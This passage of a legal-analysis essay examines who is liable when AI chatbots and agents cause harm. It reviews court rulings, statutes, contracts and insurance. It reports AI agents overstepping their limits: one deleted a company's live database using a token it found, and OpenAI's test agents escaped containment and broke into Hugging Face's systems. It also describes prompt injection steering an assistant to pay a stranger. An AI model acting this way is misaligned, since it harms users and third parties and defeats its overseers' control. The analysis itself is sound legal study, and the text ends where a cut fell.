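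Air Canada lost a case over wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But according to the page it linked to, the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

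In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, calling it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of its website, and that Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal also had to find that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. It explained that finding only briefly, and the airline had given it no information about how the chatbot worked, so an airline that presented good test results might do better.

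German courts have gone further, partly because a claimant there can get an order to stop without proving fault. On 3 April 2025 a visitor asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company, whether the two doctors who run it were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes, but they weren't, and the company's website had never claimed they were. Two more answers gave them specialist titles that don't exist. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had trained it only on accurate text, and that visitors know AI makes mistakes.

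The Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected all of this on 12 May 2026, in a judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. After the complaint, the company had added an instruction to the prompt and a filter that suppresses the German word for a medical specialist. These changes stopped the false answers, and the judges concluded that the company had enough control over the chatbot, even if nobody could explain any individual answer. They also remarked that a company that thought its customers distrusted chatbots would hardly have installed one. They did not decide whether the result would be the same if a visitor provoked a false answer with a leading question, and they allowed a further appeal.

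DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites this judgment and the Canadian one as a sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The argument from the repair is less convincing than the result. Almost any deployer can add a filter for a mistake that somebody has already pointed out, which is little evidence of its control over mistakes that nobody has seen yet. The Hamm judges' better argument for this case was that patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications.

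On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, used similar reasoning against Google. Google's search engine had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a publisher's name. The AI summary for that search began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious practices, and tied it to unrelated companies, a connection found in none of the linked pages.

In Germany, a search engine normally becomes liable for the content of other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court refused Google this protection because the summary was a new statement and only Google could influence the system that wrote it. If Google had not been liable, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the claim.

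The publisher had complained on 2 February and found a similar summary eight days later, so the judges didn't need to decide whether Google would have been liable before any complaint. Their order is interim, and Google says it will appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg that reach similar conclusions under different statutes. But Google built the system, ran it and published the result, so the case doesn't show how a court would divide liability between an airline and the developer of the model it uses.

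### Is an agent like an employee?

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal is bound by what the agent does with actual authority, which covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. The principal is also bound by what the agent does with apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe the agent has permission.

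Suppose the airline tells a human clerk never to refund uninsured economy tickets, and she promises a customer such a refund anyway. She has no actual authority to promise it. But the airline put her behind its desk, so a customer who doesn't know the rule can probably hold the airline to her promise. If the same law applied to software, a limit in the system prompt, like the private instruction to the clerk, wouldn't protect the airline, because the customer never sees it. Publishing the policy would help more, because a customer who has read it can't reasonably believe the promise.

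Employers are also liable for harm their employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, it would matter most for deletions, wrong payments and leaks. A deployer would have to pay for the harm whenever its agent did its assigned work badly enough to count as wrongful, however carefully the deployer had chosen and supervised it.

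The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American judges often follow, is against extending the employer's rule to software. It treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which can't be legal agents. A program can't agree to serve anyone or owe them loyalty. The rule is also hard to apply to software because it normally passes on liability for a wrong that the employee committed, and software has no duty of care to breach. A court would have to ask whether a careful human would have done the same thing. Whether an act falls within an employee's work can also depend on whether she meant to serve her employer, and nobody knows how to determine that for a language model.

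The main argument for extending the rule is fairness to the victim. If an airline replaces a clerk with software, and the software makes the same mistake the clerk would have made, it seems odd for the passenger to lose her claim. The airline gets the savings and can absorb the loss more easily than she can. A deployer could reply that it has less control over a model than over a clerk, because it can't see or change the training. It might also say that an agent run by an outside vendor is more like an independent contractor, and a business usually isn't liable for a contractor's carelessness.

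If an agent is treated as a tool, its contracts and statements count as the deployer's own. But the deployer is usually liable for damage the agent causes only if the victim proves that the deployer was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising it.

She may not need new law to do so, because a person's carelessness often contributes to the harm an agent causes. If an employee of the airline gave the agent an administrator's password when it only needed to read bookings, the airline is liable for the employee's carelessness under the ordinary rule. The court then has to decide what reasonable care with an agent requires, but it doesn't have to decide what kind of thing the agent is.

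### Blaming the AI

California has ruled out the simplest version of Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). In her office's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

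AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, someone who sues for negligence still has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Defendants keep every other defence, and may bring evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and the fault of anyone else involved.

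Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data after finding a password in an unrelated file. The deployer can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, which relies on nearly the same facts. Judges will have to decide when the foreseeability argument is just the barred defense reworded. The foreseeability argument should get weaker over time, because developers now publish their models' failure rates in system cards, which makes those failures hard to call unforeseeable.

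The airline can also argue that the company that trained the model was at fault, though it can't blame the model itself. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The text isn't limited to businesses, so it also covers a private person who used an AI.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), he said that businesses using agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, reports that he held the human operators accountable, not their tools. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, adds that calling an agent rogue doesn't explain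 how it got the power to do harm, and the incidents of 2026 support this.

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Ferguson's remarks indicate what companies can expect from the agency, but they aren't a rule, and an injured customer can't sue under them. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan contrasts the remarks with a dissent Ferguson wrote two years earlier. The FTC had penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and Ferguson objected to punishing a developer for how other people might misuse a general-purpose tool.

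The two positions are compatible if responsibility falls mainly on whoever deploys the tool. The FTC was still looking at developers in October, though, when it was planning to seek information and testimony from executives at the leading ones, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

### A private user's bank account

Someone who connects a personal AI assistant to her mailbox or bank account grants access just as the airline did, but different law applies. She makes few promises to the public, and rules on misleading advertising, like those in the Hamm case, apply to businesses. If her assistant emails a false accusation about a neighbour, the neighbour would probably have to show that she was careless. Her greater risk is losing her own money, which her bank may or may not have to refund.

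In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what a consumer can lose to unauthorised transfers, to $50 if she reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft. A transfer counts as unauthorised only if someone else started it without her authority and she got no benefit from it. The rules also exclude transfers by anyone to whom she gave the card or password herself, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. Congress passed the Act in 1978, with relatives and friends in mind more than software. Applied to an assistant, it would probably work like this:

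| What happened | Can she get a refund as an unauthorised transfer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| She approved the payee and the amount | Almost certainly not | She made the payment herself |
| The assistant bought the wrong thing under a general permission | Probably not | She supplied the access, and the purchase was for her |
| Text planted in an email made the assistant pay a stranger | Unsettled | A thief caused the payment, using access that she supplied |
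| A thief stole the assistant's credential and used it directly | Probably yes | The thief never had her permission |

Prompt injection falls between two kinds of fraud that banks already deal with. If a thief tricks a customer into revealing her password and then uses it to transfer money, American regulators treat the transfer as unauthorised. If he tricks her into sending the money herself, banks generally treat it as authorised and she bears the loss. If he tricks her AI assistant into sending it, she can argue that a stranger took control of her account, while the bank can argue that the assistant was her tool, so legally she sent the money herself. A court that strictly applied the bank's argument would rule against her, which seems harsh when she never saw the payment.

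Under credit card law, a cardholder owes at most $50 for charges by someone who had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), Martin, an Alabama man, had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the bill came to about $5,300. The court made Martin pay because he had handed over the card voluntarily. A spending limit typed into an AI assistant's instructions is much like the one Martin gave his associate. If the card issuer had enforced the limit, it would have declined the excess charges.

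Under European Union rules, a bank must refund a payment that its customer didn't consent to, and a record showing that someone used her credentials doesn't by itself prove that she consented. However, she can lose her right to a refund if she was grossly negligent, and a bank might argue that giving her password to an assistant was grossly negligent.

A user who approves a payment usually loses her claim against the bank, even if she approved it without reading it. Suppose someone has altered the account number on a genuine invoice, the assistant fills in the payment, and she confirms it. Since October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the customer if they don't match. If the bank skips this check and the money goes to the wrong account, it may have to refund her. If it warns her and she confirms anyway, she will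 probably bear the loss.

But her approval shouldn't settle a claim against the company that built the assistant. She can argue that the approval screen hid the one fact that mattered. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved more than half of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description. The company will reply that she had the last chance to stop the payment. Where a court can divide fault, it may well accept both arguments and split the loss.

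### When the user says yes and the website says no

A user can let an assistant use her account on a website, but the assistant may still need the website's permission. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that shops on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

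In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent that favored Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Facebook could shut out Power Ventures even though users had shared their passwords with the company. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts.

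The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges concluded the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. The hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which the judges took to mean a person and not a software tool. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, whereas Power Ventures' systems had sent messages through Facebook directly.

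They also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. The court warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit isn't over.

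The ruling helps Perplexity but leaves its users slightly exposed. If the user is the one who accessed Amazon's website, she is also the one who broke any rule against using an assistant there, and the judges left contract claims open. In practice, Amazon would surely rather close a customer's account than sue her.

The judges also said that a company might still be liable if its agent had more autonomy or if its servers communicated directly with the website, as they normally would if the agent ran in the cloud. The same purchase could then count as the user's access or the company's, depending on whose computer sends the request. This would be a strange way to decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, though it may be a sensible reading of an old hacking law.

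### When the deployer is the victim

PocketOS granted the access and also suffered most of the damage when its agent deleted the live database. It would have to seek compensation from Railway, its host; Cursor, which built the agent; or Anthropic.

If California law applied, AB 316 would help PocketOS a little, because neither Cursor nor Anthropic could use the agent's autonomy as a defence. But all three potential defendants could still argue that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. In a negligence claim, California courts reduce a claimant's damages by the claimant's own share of the fault. If PocketOS had lost $100,000 and a jury found it 40 per cent at fault, it could recover at most $60,000.

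A negligence claim by PocketOS might fail before that point, because the company's lasting loss was mostly time and business, and American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. PocketOS would then have to rely on its contracts with its suppliers, which suppliers usually write to limit what they owe.

The car-rental businesses could bring claims against PocketOS because they had paid for a working reservation system and didn't have one during the outage. Unless its terms protected it, PocketOS could owe them for that even if it had been careful. But to recover money from Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, PocketOS might have to prove that one of them had been careless.

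## When is the developer liable, and can contracts or insurance move the loss?

Proving that a developer was careless is expensive. The evidence is in the developer's training records and test results, and its lawyers can argue that nobody knows how to train a model that never makes a forbidden call. Product liability could make the claim easier. If a car's brakes fail because of a manufacturing fault, the maker has to pay for the injuries, however carefully it inspected its cars. In the United States, someone harmed by an agent has to persuade a judge that the model is a product before she can use the same rule against its developer.

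### Is a model a product?

American product liability law developed around physical goods. The American Law Institute's 1990s summary of that law defines a product mainly as a tangible item distributed commercially, and excludes services. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a note to the summary records that many commentators wanted the law to treat software as a product. A model that an airline uses over the internet and pays for by the token looks a lot like a service.

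Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it suggested in passing that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court rejected a product liability claim over a scoring tool that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial, because the tool was neither tangible nor sold commercially.

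The leading case on language models is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas or expression in it. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its technology into the app. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

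Other claimants have brought similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, are suing OpenAI over his suicide, and MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists strict liability for defective design and failure to warn among their claims. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states are also suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT's conversations. These are allegations, and the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) still describes American courts as unsure whether models are products. The institute has a reason to stress this uncertainty, because it campaigns for a statute that would classify models as products, but one trial judge's ruling does little to resolve it.

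The Florida judge's distinction, that an app can be a product in its design but not in its ideas, could help people harmed by agents. A tool call that deletes a folder expresses no idea, whereas a chatbot's cruel reply is arguably expression, which American law protects strongly. If judges accept the distinction, it should be easier to apply product law to a deletion or a wrong payment than to a conversation.

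### What would the defect be?

American law recognises three kinds of defect. Applied to an airline passenger who loses a seat because the agent cancelled it wrongly, they look like this:

| Kind of defect | Legal test | What the passenger would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item differs from the maker's own design | The developer ran a faulty or wrong version of its model |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Better training or safeguards were available at a reasonable cost |
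| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The developer knew how often the model breaks rules and didn't make this clear to the airline |

Manufacturing defects carry true strict liability, but they will be rare because every customer uses the same copy of the model. In most states, courts judge design and warnings by what a reasonable maker would have done, which is close to judging whether the maker was careless. Establishing that a model is a product may therefore help the passenger less than she hopes. In California, a product can also be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is better for her in some cases. Under that test, a jury needs no expert to decide whether an assistant should empty a folder when someone asks it to tidy up.

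A developer that only supplies the model has a further defence. Under the usual American rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a finished product and that work made the product defective. A developer that never saw the airline's booking system can argue that its model was a sound component in a badly built agent. Anthropic can't make that argument for Claude Code, because it built the whole agent.

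The type of loss may matter more than any of this. Product liability covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, but generally not lost income alone. American courts disagree about whether data counts as property. PocketOS lost mainly time and business, which product liability is least likely to cover.

### When a customer hands the vendor a decision

Some laws can make a software vendor directly liable for decisions that its customers delegate to it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that screened applicants through its software. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

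Federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and their agents, the people or companies that act for them. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday could be such an agent if employers had delegated to its software the job of rejecting applicants, as Mobley alleged. She distinguished this from using a spreadsheet, where the employer sets the filter and makes the decision itself. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

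A developer of a general-purpose model is less directly involved in the decision than Workday, which designed software for screening applicants. The ruling also depends on statutes that mention agents, and most of the law on deleted files and mistaken refunds does not mention them. Still, the employers were not the only possible defendants once they had delegated a decision to a vendor. A firm that sells an airline a finished refund agent, with the rules for refusing customers built in, resembles Workday more than the company that trained the underlying model does.

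### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Developers update their models so often that there may be disputes over which directive applies, although a substantial modification can count as a new product.

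A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company that built the agent and the developer of a defective model inside it can each be liable for the full amount.

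Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a new assistant to remove duplicate photographs, and it deletes the whole family album. She would probably proceed as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her request and the empty folder. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the agent's logs and test results, while protecting trade secrets.
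2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
3. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.
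4. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that she told the agent to delete everything. It can also ask for a reduction if her own carelessness contributed.

The company may have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though countries can exclude that defence in some circumstances. The defence would be hard to use for an AI agent if the company reported in the system card that the agent sometimes oversteps.

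Even if she wins, the award may be small. If she can restore the album from a backup at no cost, she has no compensable loss under the directive. Whether she gets anything for its sentimental value depends on national law.

A business that loses its production database is in a much worse position:

| | The family album | The production database |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | The owner, as a private individual | Nobody, because companies can't claim |
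| Is the data covered? | Yes, unless she also used it for work | No, because it is professional data |
| Loss of business alone | Not covered | Not covered |

The directive excludes physical property only if its owner used it exclusively for work, but it excludes data if the owner used it for work at all. A freelance photographer who kept client pictures in the family album might recover nothing for those pictures. Neither PocketOS nor the car-rental businesses that relied on it would have had a claim under the directive. They would have needed to sue for breach of contract or under the relevant country's ordinary negligence law.

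The European Commission had planned to make those negligence claims easier to prove. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Consumers could have used it, and so could businesses, which the product directive leaves out. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

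### Hacking without a human hacker

When an agent breaks into a computer, intent is a bigger legal problem than proof of fault. Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had done what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires that the intruder acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

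Prosecuting the company instead of an employee still requires proof of intent. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". If no employee meant to break in, there is no intent to attribute to the company.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think recklessness might be enough for liability. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that it could be reckless to run a highly capable model with its safeguards off, tell it to exploit software, and leave it a route to the internet. But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional, as the blog post *Did OpenAI hack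 Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out.

This objection stands despite the two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite. In 1988 Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction although he hadn't meant to cause damage. In 2021 a judge allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had allegedly harmed a car's system by accident. Morris and Porsche both deliberately sent code to other people's machines, even though they didn't intend the damage, whereas OpenAI was trying, however badly, to keep its agents contained.

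The strongest evidence against OpenAI is that its staff restarted the tests in July after noticing agents reaching the internet in late May. The law sometimes treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain, but knowing that agents might escape again falls short of knowing that they would break into another company.

The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant "a tool, not a person", which partly answers the question of who did the accessing, though ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the ruling sets no general rule for agents. OpenAI's tests had no outside user. OpenAI chose the task and ran the agents on its own systems, so if a tool's access belongs to whoever uses the tool, the access was OpenAI's. This reasoning identifies OpenAI as the defendant, but it doesn't establish intent.

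Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent may do something the law would punish a person for doing, yet "no one could be liable under current law", in remarks quoted by Stanciuc. His warning is well founded for hacking offences. It seems too broad if it covers every claim for compensation, because a victim can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended the break-in. But if the victim lost only money and staff time, Weil could still be right, because American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

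This is awkward for an administration that wants to rely on liability instead of regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. An executive order in June had told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Yet when a senator asked about the agent incidents, FBI Director Kash Patel said the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, a description that fits none of the developers' incidents.

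Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department could still decide to make an example of a company that tested agents recklessly. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that charges are unlikely, and cites speculation that prosecutors would be more eager to bring them if a Chinese developer's agents had done the same thing.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

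Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small legal charity, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by early October.

LASST relies on California's own hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer without permission. It also cites AB 316, which prevents defendants in California from blaming an AI's autonomy. Together these answer the objection that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. But the hacking law still requires knowledge, so LASST needs to show what OpenAI's staff knew. Its most important allegation is therefore probably the one in Law360's headline, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

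LASST has a second difficulty because it was not itself hacked. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint says that staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach. That time may qualify, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue if it spent staff time responding to a threat to its mission, as long as it didn't spend that time on the lawsuit itself. But AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI can argue that the briefings are not the harm its agents caused.

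LASST is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because what he called structural reasons were keeping Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, from acting. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November on a theory that doesn't depend on hacking law. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community, by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety. The state calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues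 OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If that is right, OpenAI will find it difficult to present the breach as a surprise, at least for the later incidents.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. This defense may help OpenAI with the public, but similar failures at other companies are also evidence that such failures are foreseeable.

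The state wants an injunction, the profits from the practices it objects to, and $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty would depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the rate. It would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but could be far larger if it counted every user whom OpenAI had misled. Neither lawsuit would compensate Hugging Face for its clean-up.

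### What the suppliers' contracts say

Most businesses that lose money through an agent will first look at their contract with the supplier. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for business customers divide losses in much the same way:

| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer | The developer supplies the service as it is and doesn't promise accurate output |
| Excluded losses | Neither side can generally claim lost profits or other indirect losses |
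| Cap | The customer can usually recover no more than about a year's fees |
| Developer's indemnity | The developer defends the customer if someone claims that the service infringes a copyright, patent or similar right |
| Customer's indemnity | The customer defends the developer against claims that arise from the customer's own data or from breaking the developer's rules on use |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. The developers offer one for copyright claims, an early worry for business customers, but the standard indemnity does not apply when an agent deletes a database or pays the wrong person.

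Private users get less protection. OpenAI's standard consumer terms, which cover ChatGPT and its agent features, limit most claims to the fees paid in the past year or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 if the agent spent her savings, unless consumer law where she lives overrides the limit.

These contract terms don't bind an injured third party, because a contract limits only the rights of those who agreed to it. Suppose the airline pays a developer $50,000 a year, and the airline's agent leaks passengers' passport details. If the passengers sue the airline and win $1 million, the airline can recover at most $50,000 from the developer under the cap, even if the leak was mostly caused by the model. If the passengers sue the developer in negligence and win, the cap doesn't reduce their award. The developer may then be able to demand the money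 from the airline if the leak happened because the airline broke the rules on use.

The contracts therefore determine which company finally bears the loss, but only while both companies are solvent. If the airline goes bankrupt, its promise to indemnify the developer is worth little, and the developer is left to pay the passengers' award.

Some contractual limits on liability are also unenforceable between the companies that agreed to them. California doesn't let anyone contract out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and its Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this applies to caps as well as complete exclusions. A cap between two American businesses usually still covers ordinary carelessness. The EU's product directive forbids companies to exclude or limit by contract their liability under it to an injured person.

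The Future of Life Institute objects that these terms push liability onto deployers who can barely test the model, let alone fix it. The objection is fair for a small company like PocketOS, which accepts standard terms with a click. But a large airline can negotiate a higher cap, and it controls things the developer never sees, such as the credentials. A cap of one year's fees takes no account of who could have prevented the loss, since it would apply equally to an airline that built every sensible gate and to one that gave its agent an administrator's password.

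### What insurers will cover

The airline can also insure against the loss that the developer's contract leaves the airline to bear. That became harder on January 1, 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation. Another removes cover only for injuries such as defamation, and the third applies to policies for products and completed work. Verisk defines generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. A language model that writes tool calls seems to fit that definition, whatever the tool then does.

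These exclusions make little difference when an agent destroys data, because they apply to general liability policies, whose standard wording already excluded the loss of electronic data. PocketOS could not have relied on such a policy to cover its database even in 2025. The exclusions are more likely to matter when an agent defames someone or controls a machine that injures someone.

Digital losses usually fall under cyber policies and professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a business's services. AI exclusions are appearing in these policies too. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted one for professional and management liability that excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, it could exclude a claim because an employee had used a chatbot to draft one email. Each insurer chooses whether to add such an exclusion, so two airlines with the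 same agent may have quite different cover.

Insurers most fear losses that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million through an agent. It expects ten losses a year, totaling $10 million. If the failures are independent, more than 20 losses should occur only about once in 600 years, so the insurer can set a premium with some confidence. Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same model, and that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a faulty update costs every one of them $1 million. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but a year with a faulty update costs $10 billion. Real risks lie between these extremes, because businesses share a small number of models, but an update that breaks one company's agent may not affect another's.

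A few companies now sell insurance policies for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The *Financial Times* reported that such a policy could have covered Air Canada's loss from its chatbot, but only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. If an agent oversteps in 4 per cent of runs both in the insurer's tests and afterwards, it has performed as expected, and the business could suffer a serious loss and receive no payment.

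The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, links insurance to an audit. It tests agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes restrictions on unsafe tool calls. The company earns money from the insurance and lax audits would lead to claims, so it has some incentive to be strict. It also has an incentive to certify enough agents to build a business, and the record of claims is still too short to show which incentive matters more.

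Enforced limits make an insurer's calculation much easier. With a cap of ten refunds a day, each below $500, the insurer knows that wrong refunds can't cost the airline more than about $1.8 million a year. If the only limit is an instruction in the prompt, the insurer has to estimate both how often the model will ignore it and how much the agent could pay out before someone notices.

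## Does the absence of enforced limits count as fault?

A business is liable in negligence for leaving out a limit only if the person harmed shows that a reasonable business in the same position would have had the limit, and that it would have prevented the loss. To decide whether a business was careless to leave out a cap on refunds, a court makes a comparison similar to the one an insurer makes when it works out what the cap is worth to it.

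### Weighing a gate against the harm

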